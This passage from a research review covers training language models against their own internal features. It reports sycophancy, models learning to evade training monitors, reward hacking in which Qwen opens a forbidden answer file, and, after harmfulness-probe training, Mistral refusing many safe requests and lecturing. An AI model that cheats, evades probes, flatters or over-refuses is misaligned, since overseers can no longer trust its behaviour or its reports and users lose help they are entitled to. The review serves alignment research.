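Improving the training data is not always an option. Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied a stage in the training of the language model OLMo 3 7B that makes it more sycophantic. They measured sycophancy by asking the model a factual question, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it gave in. At this stage, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A language model that checked the pairs flagged fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, more often because of the worse answer than the better one. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

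This probably happened because most of the better answers came from a large model and most of the worse ones from a small model, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo may have learned this general difference between the models even though hardly any individual pair of answers showed it.

Fel and colleagues left the data alone and penalised the model's reliance on a direction for sycophancy:

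loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of [(∇s · v)(h · v)]²

Here, s is how strongly the model prefers the better answer, and ∇s · v is how fast s changes when activity moves along v. This penalty applies the idea behind Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to an internal direction. It is zero if the direction is inactive or has no influence on the preference.

With this penalty, the model made nearly all the usual gains on general benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed close to its level before this stage. Preventative steering did moderately well. Filtering the data, inoculation prompting and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward worked little better than lowering the learning rate, because they gave up useful learning to avoid sycophancy. The penalty also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

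Here the internal method clearly beat the obvious alternatives, but this had little to do with whether people could interpret the direction. The text that activated it most strongly was mainly formatting and the ends of sentences, much as for a random direction, so someone using the second step of concept ablation fine-tuning would probably have rejected it. Better evidence for the direction's label came from a causal test, in which adding it to the model's activity made the model's answers more sycophantic.

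### Features as rewards

Goodfire's researchers have also used internal features to reward good behaviour. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma 3 12B to hallucinate less, that is, to make fewer false claims. Training a model to be accurate is expensive if another model has to look up every claim. But a network's activity often indicates that a claim is doubtful even when the network states it confidently, and a probe can read this cheaply. The method works as follows:

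1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checks them by searching the web.
2. The researchers train probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's internal activity.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Other probes grade the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards good grades, provided the text is also readable and relevant.

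The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which reduced mistakes in the rest of the answer. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring answers, which a developer could do without training on the probes.

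Training did little harm to Gemma's other abilities. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its results on nine other benchmarks hardly changed. Gemma made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

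Prasad and colleagues also asked Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. When each method was used to choose the best of 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The researchers did not train a second model with Gemini's verdicts as the reward, so it is unclear how much quality was lost by using the cheaper probes.

### How simpler methods compare

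Direct comparisons with simpler methods are rare. The best known is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well different methods can make a finished model bring a given concept into its answers. The researchers used 500 concepts on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

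score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a method gets no credit for forcing in the concept at the expense of sense. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in a text:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
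| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. The direction that best detects a concept may not be the one along which the network's behaviour changes. The probe's direction also worked less well as a constraint on training. On pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds, Fel and colleagues reached about 80% accuracy in the worst group when they penalised a probe's direction, and about 90% when they penalised the difference of averages.

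Poor labels partly explain the sparse autoencoders' result. A language model had named the features, and many of the names referred to particular words rather than broader ideas. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

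This only narrows the gap. The LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used different and apparently easier ones, on which prompting improved too. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than in a product.

*AxBench* tests control of a finished model, so it doesn't show which method is best during training. A prompt can make a model write about baseball, but it doesn't determine what a model learns from thousands of pairs of answers. For training, inoculation prompts and better data are fairer comparisons, and the results so far are mixed. Selected safe examples worked as well as steering against emergent misalignment, while the internal penalty worked better against sycophancy.

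### Should developers train on interpretations at all?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to interpret it. His argument applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. Suppose a company has a probe that detects lies, and trains its model to lower the probe's reading. Training would reward a model that lies less, but it would equally reward one that lies as often without setting off the probe. In the second case, the company would be worse off than before, because it could no longer use the probe to check for lies. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) recounts research showing that models can learn to evade a monitor used in training.

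Neel Nanda, a co-author of the work on concept ablation fine-tuning, disagreed in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). Libon and colleagues agree with Nanda in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and argue that both the benefits and the risk to interpretability tools deserve more experiments.

One reply to Mowshowitz is that some methods, such as concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering, change what a model learns without rewarding it based on a reading of its internals. Neither method gives the model a score to lower, so the objection applies to them less directly. Fel and colleagues see less of a difference between these methods and internal rewards. They follow earlier work that groups ablation, steering and internal rewards together as ways to "explain away" an unwanted concept during training.

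Another response is to separate the measure used for checking from the one used for training. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could not alter the activity the probes measured. They report that Gemma learned the intended behaviour rather than evading the probes, but acknowledge that longer training might change this.

Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, which they refitted throughout training. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. New probes could still separate the finished model's honest answers from its dishonest ones, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model.

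This is good evidence against the claim that such training always destroys the means of checking. But fitting a new probe requires examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, which a company can supply for a fault it knows about. The new probe would be a poor replacement for an old one that the company relied on to warn of problems nobody had noticed. Libon and colleagues also do not establish what would happen under stronger optimisation, which matters most for the largest models.

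Developers could also apply constraints only rarely. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) comes close to this with a penalty that takes effect only when fine-tuning pushes a chosen feature further in the harmful direction than in the original model, leaving everything else free to change. Misalignment could still return if training continued long enough. Fel and colleagues describe rules that apply only in a given context, such as ignoring an attribute only when another feature is active. A narrow constraint should disturb the network less, but it is an open question how many constraints a developer can add before the readings become unreliable.

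Even when a model does not evade a probe, the probe may describe good behaviour poorly. Libon and colleagues also trained models against probes for harmfulness. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. This answer was harmless, but many others were garbled, especially those from Mistral 7B. Fel and colleagues used a direction in a frozen copy of the model as the reward and cut Mistral's harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01. However, the model then refused 20% of safe requests, up from 2%, and after much longer training some answers became long moral lectures.

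### What would count as success

A falling score cannot settle the dispute over whether it reflects better behaviour. A convincing result would have to show, with a measure not used in training, that behaviour stays improved on new tasks. Orgad and colleagues add that the method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and leave other abilities intact.

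Fel and colleagues' experiment on cheating meets more of these conditions than most. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file that the model was not allowed to open gave the exact value. The model could succeed by opening the file or by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward:

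new reward = reward − λ · cheating score

Each attempt's score was its strongest reading along the cheating direction, relative to other attempts at the same problem. The model soon almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. Using a random direction instead had no such effect. Discarding every attempt that opened the file prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

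The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess:

| Model | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99% | 1% |
| Internal cheating score subtracted | 0.4% or less | 48% to 71% |

The number of times a model opens a file does not depend on any probe, so it independently confirms the improvement. The probes also remained useful. When the score served only as a reward, the original probe's accuracy on the number task fell from 98% to 87–90%, but a newly fitted probe reached 97–98%.

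One reservation is that the chess task closely resembles the training task, since in both the model can gain by opening a forbidden file. Another is that software can easily detect when a model opens a file, so penalizing this directly would have been a tougher baseline than discarding attempts. Internal scores would be more valuable for misconduct that leaves no such record, but an independent measure of that misconduct is also harder to find.

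The hallucination result is less well confirmed. Gemini provided the labels for the probes and also judged the finished system. Gemma could therefore have learned, through the probes, to match Gemini's mistaken judgements, and the evaluation would have counted this as progress. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which reduces the risk, but using a different grader would have been a better test.

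New tasks must also include the situations in which the fault is most likely to return. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies for emergent misalignment can make a model look safe in general while it still misbehaves in certain contexts. That study did not test preventative steering, so it is unknown whether steering leaves the same kind of fault. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions would not be enough to rule it out.
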